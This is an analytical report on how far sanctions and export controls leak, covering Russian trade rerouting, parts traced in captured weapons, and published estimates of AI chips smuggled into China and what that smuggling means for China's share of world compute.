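Nobody can audit the Russian government's books in this way. Russia also stopped publishing detailed trade figures after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so researchers reconstruct its trade from other countries' records. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022) uses data from 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russian trade. *CHP Q2 2026 Report* (2026), from the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, tracks "common high-priority" goods, the items Russia most needs for its weapons. Its data cover 97–98%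 of Russian imports but leave out the United Arab Emirates and are incomplete for Hong Kong and Kazakhstan. All three are trading hubs or neighbours that goods might pass through, so the missing few per cent could include a disproportionate share of the leakage.

The simplest test is to measure whose trade changed after the sanctions began, and by how much. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the barriers between them. They estimated the change specific to each pair of countries by comparing the pair's trade with its own past trade and adjusting for anything that changed either country's trade with all its partners in a given year.

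They found that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced trade between Russia and the sanctioning states by about 24%, relative to Russia's trade with other countries. Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey grew by more than the model predicts from the loss of Western trade alone. Converted to percentages, the estimated increases are about 140% for India, 40% for China and 23% for Turkey. The authors infer that the cost of trading with Russia fell for all three countries, and suggest that their governments probably helped lower it.

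The model estimates these costs indirectly, from trade it cannot otherwise explain, so they could include freight, payment problems, paperwork or anything else that makes trade harder. The percentages also depend on which countries serve as the comparison group. Yalcin and colleagues warn against relying on the exact percentages and have more confidence in the ranking, which puts India first.

The 24% fall covers trade in both directions, including many goods that nobody banned, so it doesn't mean that 76% of banned goods still got through. Results also differ widely between models. *How War Distorts International Trade* (2026) estimates that exports from sanctioning states to Russia were 77.5% lower in 2023 than exports on comparable routes from other countries. It covers flows in one direction only, which may explain part of the difference, but the gap is wide enough that neither figure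 should be quoted without its method.

Product-level data can measure leakage more directly. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) studies monthly exports from the EU and Britain between 2017 and 2023. It focuses on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks.

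Exports to these countries might have grown for reasons other than sanctions evasion, so the study made three comparisons at once: sanctioned goods against other goods, the period before sanctions against the period after, and these three countries against the rest of the world. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 25–45%. The increase began within weeks of the sanctions, with no sign of it before. The three countries also began exporting more of the same goods to Russia.

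The paper then compares two records of the same shipments. If Germany records an export to Kyrgyzstan, Kyrgyzstan should normally record a matching import. The two sides' figures roughly agreed from 2017 to 2021, but in 2022 the imports that the three countries recorded fell more than 40 percentage points short of the matching exports. Over $2 billion of goods went missing in both 2022 and 2023, apparently because they entered Russia in transit and stayed there. These missing goods accounted for about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries.

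Even so, the extra exports of sanctioned goods declared as going to these three countries, including those that disappeared on the way, equalled only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025), in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, put the overall figure below 10% but found that it exceeded 50% for numerous products. A restriction can therefore seem effective overall while failing for the few components that matter most.

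The 10% figure is only an estimate for one route. It omits European goods that reached Russia through Turkey, the Emirates or Hong Kong, and it includes some that buyers in Central Asia may have kept. It also doesn't measure mislabeling, such as describing an industrial X-ray machine as a dental one. The paper tested for mislabeling separately and found little sign that it mattered much overall.

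**Replacement by other suppliers.** Russia can also replace a banned product with one made elsewhere. A German machine tool that reaches Russia through Kyrgyzstan is leakage from EU sanctions, but a Chinese machine tool sold directly to Russia is not, because China never banned the sale. Economists call the second case trade diversion, but in export control "diversion" refers to the first. Both weaken the restriction, but inspecting more German exports can reduce only the leakage.

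For Russia, replacement by other suppliers seems to have mattered more than rerouting through the customs union. Chupilkin and colleagues found that Chinese exports of sanctioned goods with military uses grew significantly faster than exports of other goods, and Turkish exports showed a similar pattern. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) also found that direct EU shipments fell sharply while China, India and Turkey increased their sales of comparable goods to Russia. KSE Institute (2026) reports that high-priority goods used to come mostly from Europe and now come overwhelmingly from China, and it doubts that the old trade simply moved to Central Asia.

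A report covered in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* finds that flows of some high-priority goods from Central Asia to Russia grew in 2025. This is consistent with the route carrying a small share of the total, since a few products may still be moving along it freely.

Russian oil exports show how much the choice of measure matters. In the year after the EU embargo and the price cap of December 2022, Russia's seaborne crude exports to the coalition fell by about 91%, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), but other buyers took so much more that the total volume hardly changed. The embargo therefore looks almost perfect when measured by the coalition's imports, but seems to have had almost no effect on Russia's total exports. Neither measure shows whether the policy worked, because the price cap was meant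 to reduce Russia's revenue while keeping its oil on the market.

The choice of starting date can also mislead. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimates trade from satellite images of ports rather than customs declarations. It finds that Russian crude had already moved away from Western buyers before the embargo took effect in December 2022. An analyst who compared the months just before and after that date would miss most of the shift.

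Russia permits "parallel imports", branded goods that traders bring in without the trademark owner's consent. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) reports official figures of $20.9 billion for January to November 2025, down 45% from a year earlier. Russia had removed cosmetics and perfumes from the list of goods it counts, so the fall does not necessarily mean that enforcement improved.

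Customs records can be falsified as well as incomplete. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that codes for sanctioned products disappeared from customs records at the end of 2024, although the companies that traded in them remained active. It concluded that officials had probably altered the registry deliberately. Once people know that researchers are using a data source, they have a reason to falsify it, so a sudden fall in recorded leakage may reflect falsified records rather than a real decline.

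### Tracing parts from captured weapons

Physical evidence avoids some of these problems. Investigators take apart a captured weapon or its wreckage and photograph the markings on each component, which can identify the manufacturer and often the date of production. If a part has a serial or batch number, the manufacturer may be able to say who first bought it. Investigators can then ask that buyer where the part went next, and do the same with each later buyer until someone refuses to answer or has no records.

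In January 2024, Russia fired a North Korean ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, found more than 290 foreign electronic components in the wreckage. About three-quarters were linked to companies based in the United States, and most of those with date codes came from between 2021 and 2023. The wreckage showed that after more than fifteen years of UN sanctions, North Korea was still obtaining recent Western electronics and building them into missiles within a couple of years of their manufacture.

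Date codes can show that a component did not come from old stock, since a component made after a ban took effect must also have reached the target after that date. An older component proves much less, since the target may have bought it legally. An American brand does not show that an American company sold the part to a forbidden buyer. The part may have been made in Asia, it may have passed through several distributors, or it may be counterfeit.

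Examining recovered weapons for foreign parts can prove that leakage happened and sometimes expose the route, but it cannot show how much leaked in total. The recovered weapons are not a random sample of those a country makes, and investigators don't know how many parts it tried and failed to buy. Finding 200 foreign chips in one missile doesn't show whether the country could build ten such missiles or a thousand.

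Wreckage also leaves out goods that are not built into weapons. RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine* lists microelectronics, navigation equipment and advanced machine tools among the goods Russia needs for its missiles and drones. The electronics and navigation equipment may turn up on a battlefield, but machine tools in a factory and AI chips in a data centre will not.

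### Who supplies a sanctioned country, and why

*Busted Sanctions* (2015), by the political scientist Bryan Early, classifies the outsiders who undermine sanctions according to their motives. Many are firms in third countries that simply want to profit from the high prices a sanctioned country will pay. Others are governments that want the target to survive and will pay for it themselves, through aid, cheap credit or subsidised goods. An essay for E-International Relations summarises the theory.

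Early found that traders who undercut sanctions often work from the sender's allies rather than from countries hostile to it. Allied countries tend to have open economies, good ports and reliable banks, which help any trading business, legitimate or not. Their governments can also expect the sender to hesitate before damaging an alliance over some lost exports. For example, Dubai became a major source of goods for Iran, although the United Arab Emirates is a close American partner.

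Iraq's customers fit this pattern fairly well. Turkey belonged to NATO, and Jordan and Egypt were American partners. The exception, Syria, became Iraq's largest customer after the two countries reopened a pipeline in 2000. The Iraq Survey Group reports that Syria paid about $6 a barrel less than the UN-approved price. It could use this oil at home and export its own at the full market price. Syria was also more willing than any other neighbour to let military goods cross its territory, so its motives were political as well as financial.

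Cuba has relied on both political patrons and commercial suppliers. Soon after the United States imposed its embargo, the Soviet Union began giving Cuba extensive aid, while companies from America's commercial rivals took over some of the lost trade. Soviet aid ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, but Cuba later found new patrons in Venezuela and China and expanded its trade with Canada, Mexico and much of Europe. Aid can keep a target going even when supplying it is unprofitable, but only for as long as the patron is willing and able to pay. Trade doesn't depend on a patron's support because suppliers profit from it.

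India appears to buy Russian oil more for commercial gain than to support Russia. According to *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), the coalition's leaders asked India to join the sanctions, but India declined and bought more Russian crude at a discount. China is harder to classify because its firms profit from selling to Russia and its government also has political reasons to let them.

A supplier's motive affects how it responds to enforcement. A trader will stop when the likely penalty outweighs the profit. KSE Institute reports that the threat of US secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country, has been a powerful way to curb sales of high-priority goods to Russia through third countries. Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting in products that usually depend on bank finance, which suggests that cautious banks deterred some of it. A patron, by contrast,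 may accept the penalty in order to keep supporting the target.

The motive for breaking sanctions also affects what researchers can measure. Commercial trade usually leaves a customs record, even if the description or destination is false, while military aid and secret credit may leave none. For AI chips, traders are likely to be the main concern, because China has no patron that makes its own advanced chips. Early's work suggests looking for these traders in countries friendly to the United States as well as in those that oppose it.

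## Estimating how many AI chips get through

Chinese developers can use chips that are smuggled, lawfully imported, rented abroad or made in China. Smuggling estimates count only the first group. A low estimate would therefore not show that the controls were working, since Chinese companies might be renting the chips they need.

### Which routes break the law

It is a crime in the United States to wilfully export a controlled chip to China without a licence, but reselling that chip inside China is legal. Dealers there can therefore advertise fairly openly, and researchers can count the advertisements.

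Lawful sales to China have changed with the American rules. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the A100, the H100's predecessor. For about a year after that, Nvidia sold them the A800 and H800, its first models made for China, and then the much weaker H20 until April 2025. Licensed sales have since become possible again. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that US officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though not all of these chips were necessarily delivered.

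Renting, which was mostly lawful until the new rule of November 2026, may be the largest route. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives a median estimate of about 1 million H100e for rented compute. That is more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips, but the rental figure is its least certain.

ChinaTalk counts Huawei's chips as Chinese home production, but any that TSMC made in breach of the rules are leakage. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, note that TSMC in Taiwan made some of Huawei's Ascend chips and came under investigation for it.

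### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and the chips they run on, published the most detailed estimate of smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the group estimated the flow separately at each end and combined the results. It used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly pick a random value for each uncertain number and calculate the total, producing a spread of possible answers.

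The first estimate, which covers diversion, starts from 12 public allegations from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. The two largest, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 H100e, or nearly 90% of the total.

In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, including one of the company's co-founders (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that the men sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI converts this sum into about 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s, a Blackwell model with about 2.5 times the processing capacity of an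 H100. That gives 40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 = 140,000 H100e, close to the 141,000 in Epoch AI's list.

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most were Blackwells, which are more powerful.

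If every allegation were true and every chip had arrived, the total would be the known quantity divided by the detection rate. For example, if the public learns of a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is four times the known quantity. The middle column of the table shows the result of this division for the full 282,000.

| Detection rate | All 282,000 H100e counted | 153,000 H100e counted, after discounts |
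|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 612,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Dividing 282,000 by the median detection rate of 25% gives 1.1 million, far above the published median, mainly because Epoch AI reduces the 282,000 before dividing. Prosecutors specify only $510 million of Super Micro servers as having reached China, but they also say that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth arrived. For Megaspeed, where the evidence comes from journalists rather than an indictment, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did. It then assumes that about 80% of what the sources report is accurate.

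At the midpoint of each range, Super Micro accounts for about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 55,500. The ten smaller cases add 30,000, for a total of roughly 191,000. The right-hand column starts from 80% of that total, or 153,000. Its results are close to the full model's diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The small remaining difference probably comes from using midpoints where the model uses whole ranges, and from doubts about the smaller cases.

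The 25% detection rate is an educated guess. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It expects investigators to find a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because once they catch a repeat offender they can often trace earlier shipments too. That seems reasonable for a company like Super Micro, which keeps invoices and emails, but less so for a broker who moves a few dozen chips at a time. The report gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% in its main text, but 10% to 60% in one of its notes.

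### Counting the dealers in China

The second estimate, based on resale, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI therefore assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and a wider range of 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer journalists were counting dealers.

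Sales per dealer are much more uncertain. The model generally uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit to 40,000 a year for April to July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. The model also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through a dealer, so it adds an allowance for companies that import chips without one.

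As a rough illustration for 2024, 75 dealers selling 1,500 chips each would sell 112,500. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 137,000 chips. This estimate would double if the average dealer sold 3,000, which no survey of shopfronts can rule out. Many of the sellers that the *Journal* found were handling only dozens of chips. At the other extreme, the policy analyst Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, cites interviews with eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in one reported order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, $100 million would buy about 2,000 chips. A few networks of this size could outsell all the small shops together.

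Through 2025, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still above the midpoint of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values and the model averages individual simulated results instead of the medians.

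For example, suppose that two methods are each equally likely to give an answer of 1, 2 or 9, so that each has a median of 2. Averaging one answer from each method produces nine equally likely results, with a median of 5. The median rises because a single high answer is enough to pull up an average.

Averaging also narrows the range. The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either estimate alone. The narrower range is harder to justify because the two estimates share some evidence, so a mistake in one is less likely to offset a mistake in the other. Five of the smaller cases appear in both lists, and the $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in mid-2025 may include servers from the Super Micro case. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell how much the two estimates overlap.

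The two estimates agree partly because they draw on the same reports, so their combined range is probably too narrow. A cautious reading would allow for a total of around 200,000 H100e. The overlap doesn't count any chips twice, because the model averages the estimates instead of adding them.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two other estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. According to CNAS, they simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server makers, and send some of what they buy to China.

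ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e. The table compares these results with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's own comparison gives slightly different figures for CNAS because Epoch AI reran the model.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | taken from CNAS | 169,000 |
| The same in H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
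| Chips smuggled in 2025 | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| The same in H100e | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total in H100e, with 90% range | none | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Part of the gap comes from how each group converts chips into H100e. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 chips from 2024 as H100s or equivalents, while CNAS assumed in its model that about a third were older A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's capacity. Epoch AI counts about a quarter more chips than the other two sources combined. It also assumes that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which makes its H100e total nearly 50% larger than ChinaTalk's.

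The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement to within a factor of two is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and the resale half of Epoch AI's model uses a method and some numbers from the same authors. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and they are sensitive to single events. News of the Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

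Grunewald and Fist also checked their estimate against data from outside the model. They found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They rightly call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since several dealers may advertise the same stock or chips they don't yet have. They still conclude that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Their simulation doesn't support that much confidence, because its 90% range starts at about 17,000.

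Their earlier forecast is a reason for caution about estimates made before any large smuggling case is public. In October 2023, they gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Less than two years later, their median estimate for 2024 was 11 times as high.

### How much depends on two cases

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases also show how misleading a guessed detection rate can be. Without them, the allegations on Epoch AI's list total about 30,000 H100e. An analyst who knew only about the smaller cases and assumed a detection rate of 25% would have estimated a total of 120,000 H100e, less than half of what the public allegations now add up to. If the two large cases are broadly as alleged, the smaller ones made up well under a quarter of all smuggling.

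When a few very large schemes account for most of the smuggled chips, the detection rate jumps each time one is discovered. Analysts can't tell from the known cases whether another scheme of that size is still hidden. This is a good reason to take the top of the range seriously, even though no public evidence points to a specific third case that large.

The allegations have become firmer in only one of the two cases. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of the three men charged, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Prosecutors had accused him of helping to stage dummy servers for an inspection after the real ones went to China. His plea makes it very unlikely that the scheme was a misunderstanding, but it doesn't establish that all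 $2.5 billion of servers reached China. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

No court has tested the evidence against Megaspeed. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, the Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing. Megaspeed reportedly rented much of its hardware to the Chinese company Alibaba, so some of the missing chips could be serving a Chinese customer from a data centre abroad that Nvidia's staff did not visit. Those chips should be counted under remote access, which was largely lawful at the time, rather than as smuggled.

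That uncertainty changes the estimate substantially. With a detection rate of 25%, the simplified calculation above gives a total of 612,000 H100e. Removing Megaspeed lowers the total to about 434,000. If all 50,000 missing chips went to China, it rises to about 790,000.

### Evidence that appeared later in 2026

In October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The shipments passed through Malaysia and Singapore, and Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates them to 2023 and 2024. His case is not among those Epoch AI listed in April.

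The price in one purchase order can be used to estimate how many chips the money would buy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the order would cover 216 chips at about $35,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. The actual H100e figure could be lower, because some of the servers contained A100s.

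The model already assumes that investigators missed most of the smuggling in 2024, and Lui's alleged shipments are an example of what they missed. Finding them raises the detection rate slightly and leaves the total about the same, so it would be wrong to divide these 8,500 by the detection rate and add the result to the total. A new case should raise the estimate only if it is larger than the model predicts, or if such cases keep appearing more often than predicted. The Super Micro case was large enough to raise it, but Lui's is not.

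Anyone converting a reported sum into a number of chips needs to know which price it reflects, since $1 billion buys far fewer chips at Chinese resale prices than at American ones. Lui allegedly paid about $35,000 a chip, while the Chinese customer for 2,400 H100s paid $50,000, roughly 40% more. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices may be one and a half to two times what the server maker charges.

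Searches of public records turn up much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together these are worth about $15 million, compared with billions in the Super Micro case.

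C4ADS could count only chips that available documents named explicitly, and the contracts covered about half a year, so the low totals are not evidence that smuggling is rare. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the chips are often buried in large orders covering many products. Not every purchase proves recent smuggling, either. One state institute bought four A100s, which could have entered China lawfully before October 2022 and been resold since. The contracts are better evidence of who wants restricted chips, and how easily they can buy them, than of how many there are.

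Customs data are more informative about volume. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison that uses the same method researchers applied to trade between Europe and Russia's neighbours. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap would make sense if smugglers hid the destination when the servers left Malaysia but had less reason to lie to Chinese customs.

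The gap of $3.2 billion would be about 90,000 H100e at the price on Lui's purchase order. It would be about 180,000 at the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro, where half the chips are Blackwells, which provide more computing power per dollar. This calculation doesn't require a guess about the detection rate or depend on journalists finding a willing smuggler. However, the two countries may classify servers differently, and not every server contains AI chips. The calculation also covers just one route, and adding it to the other estimates could count some chips from the known cases twice. Even so, it makes a total in the low tens of thousands very hard to believe.

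None of these figures describes smuggling in 2026. Licensed sales may have reduced demand for smuggled chips, and the arrests have disrupted some of the larger suppliers. But the limits on renting that took effect in November give Chinese companies a new reason to want their own chips.

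## Working out what a partly enforced restriction still achieves

The chips that reach China illegally weaken the controls but don't cancel them. A partly enforced ban still raises prices, because smugglers charge for the risk they take, and it limits how much buyers can get, because smugglers can move only so much. Buyers also wait longer and often settle for older or weaker goods. The best recent evidence on prices comes from Russia.

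### The prices Russia pays

Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by Fortune (2025). The price therefore roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2), and the price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled. Russia was paying more for fewer bearings, which anyone looking only at the value of the trade would mistake for a failure of the sanctions.

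In the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) also measured how much more Russia pays for high-priority goods than other buyers do. In 2025 Chinese sellers charged Russia about four times what they charged other customers, a premium of about 300%. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war, partly because sellers outside China charged it close to world prices, or less, for the two most valuable groups of goods. The overall premium is the better measure of what the controls cost Russia, because without them it could have bought at world prices.

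Neither premium proves that the controls raised prices. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because its factories wanted better versions of the same goods. The Chinese premium also didn't jump after December 2023, when the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled this trade. The French research centre CEPII finds a much smaller price rise of 12% across all Russian imports after the invasion, and attributes part of it to transport and insurance.

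The quantities fell more clearly. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the value of Russia's total imports of these goods fell by more than half for long periods, although its arms factories needed more of them. Trade values can understate the effect of a restriction, because if spending halves while prices rise by 50%, the quantity falls by two-thirds.

Computer-controlled machine tools are the exception. Russia imports more of them than before the controls, even though Chinese sellers charge it about four times what others pay. A higher price does little to constrain a buyer who badly wants the goods and can afford them, and several of China's technology companies can afford very high prices.

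### How far CoCom held back Soviet computing

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the Soviet delay by comparing when equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers. The American lead ranged from at least three years for memory devices to more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage. Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind, and most of them probably followed American designs. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a review from the late 1980s, put the average Soviet lag in technology with both civilian and military uses at about five to ten years, and the gap did not appear to be closing.

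The lag persisted despite huge leakage. A KGB officer gave the West internal documents on the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. They recorded more than 3,500 requests for hardware and documents as fully satisfied between 1976 and 1980, about half of all requests. The Soviets estimated that roughly 70% of the items they acquired were under Western export controls. The National Academies panel warned that the officials who wrote these reports may have exaggerated their successes.

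The CIA blamed the gap on the Soviet system, so CoCom should not get credit for all of it. Central planning left computer makers short of critical components, factories sacrificed quality to meet production quotas, and secrecy led institutes to duplicate each other's work. The CIA did not list Western export controls among the reasons.

Equipment alone achieved little at a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia. A Japanese company built the factory to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that resists radiation. The company handed it over in December 1976, the same year it stopped making this kind of memory. The factory could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because of poor-quality Soviet metals, according to the report.

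The National Academies panel concluded from such difficulties that losing a few units of a product seldom mattered, because copying it usually depends on skills and infrastructure that the product does not reveal. The exception was equipment that makes other goods, such as precision grinders for ball bearings. The panel even suggested that relying on outdated Western technology may have left the Soviet Union further behind.

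CoCom may still have contributed to the lag. It restricted sales of complete factories and detailed production know-how, which the CIA expected would narrow particular gaps, at least temporarily, if they came from the West or Japan. But nobody has separated CoCom's effect from the effect of central planning, so the 5 to 10 years should not be quoted as the delay that export controls can produce.

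According to the CIA, the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority, low-volume military and civilian projects, while other users faced shortages and delays. Chip restrictions are likely to have a similarly uneven effect. A weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred processors will probably get them under almost any realistic level of enforcement, but a partly enforced control can do much more to constrain a company that wants 100,000 of them to train and run commercial models.

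AI chips also differ from most of what the Soviet Union acquired. A Chinese developer can use a smuggled chip immediately, without copying it, but each chip adds only its own processing power. China also has competing chip designers and AI developers, so most of the CIA's explanations for the Soviet lag do not apply to it.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025 made up about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. That implies China had about 2 million of the world's 22 million H100e, or roughly 9%. Without the smuggled chips, it would have had about 1.3 million, or 6%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) separately counts the chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully or made at home, and puts China's share at just over 5%.

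The table repeats the calculation for the whole range of the smuggling estimate. The world total stays fixed because smuggled chips would otherwise have gone to buyers elsewhere.

| Smuggled H100e | China's total H100e | Smuggled part of China's total | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 million | 0% | 6% |
| 290,000 (low) | 1.6 million | 18% | 7% |
| 660,000 (median) | 2.0 million | 33% | 9% |
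| 1.6 million (high) | 2.9 million | 55% | 13% |

Smuggling therefore increased China's compute by about half at the median. That is a large gain for Chinese developers, but how much of the controls' effect it undid depends on how much compute China would have bought in an open market. Suppose China would have held 20% of the world's compute, or 4.4 million H100e. Perfect enforcement would have cut that by 3.1 million, and smuggling restored 0.66 million, leaving almost four-fifths of the effect. If China would have held only 10%, smuggling undid about three-quarters of the effect. Any percentage estimate of how well the controls work therefore depends on a guess about what China would have bought without them.

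The biggest omission is remote access. Adding ChinaTalk's median estimate of about 1 million rented H100e would raise the compute available to Chinese companies to 3 million H100e, or about 14% of the world total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, slightly below the 56% calculated from these numbers. Rented chips are easier to take away, however, because a foreign data centre can cut off a tenant when the rules change, whereas a company that has smuggled a chip into China can use it until it breaks.

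The 6% in the top row also includes the Huawei chips that TSMC made in breach of the rules. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's arithmetic, and Huawei's 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis counts about 1.3 million Ascend chips shipped by Huawei in 2024 and 2025. Even if each had needed two dies, TSMC's dies could have covered them all. With full enforcement, China's share would probably have been below 5%.

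### What a fixed budget buys

If Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, normally costs about $40,000, a company with $100 million can buy 2,500 of them. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices are 1.5 to 2 times as high, which would cut that number to between about 1,250 and 1,670. The same budget would then buy a third to a half less compute.

The loss for a whole data centre is smaller because smuggling does not raise the cost of land, buildings or electricity. If chips and servers normally make up half the total cost, the same premiums reduce the compute a company can afford by 20–33%. A company that can raise more money may not lose any compute.

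Chinese-made chips are also expensive for the computing power they provide. Epoch AI compared the B300 with Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, and found that the B300 performs about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar if Huawei charges about $20,000. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei now wants more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier. At that price, the B300's advantage grows to more than six times. Even a smuggled B300 at $60,000 to $80,000 would perform three to four times as many calculations per dollar as the Huawei chip, which helps explain why companies still buy from smugglers. Huawei's chip compares better on memory speed, which matters more for some work.

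The controls explain only part of Huawei's price rise, since there is a worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. But Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* reports that Chinese chipmakers have turned increasingly to the grey market since the United States tightened its HBM controls in December 2024, often paying several times what buyers elsewhere do.

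### Delays, weaker chips and shortages in 2026

A shortage of compute can also be expressed as a delay. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so it doubles every nine months. If a country's compute grows at that rate, losing half of it sets the country back by nine months. Losing a third, as China would have done without smuggled chips, sets it back by about five. China's compute is probably growing more slowly than the world's, which would make the delay longer.

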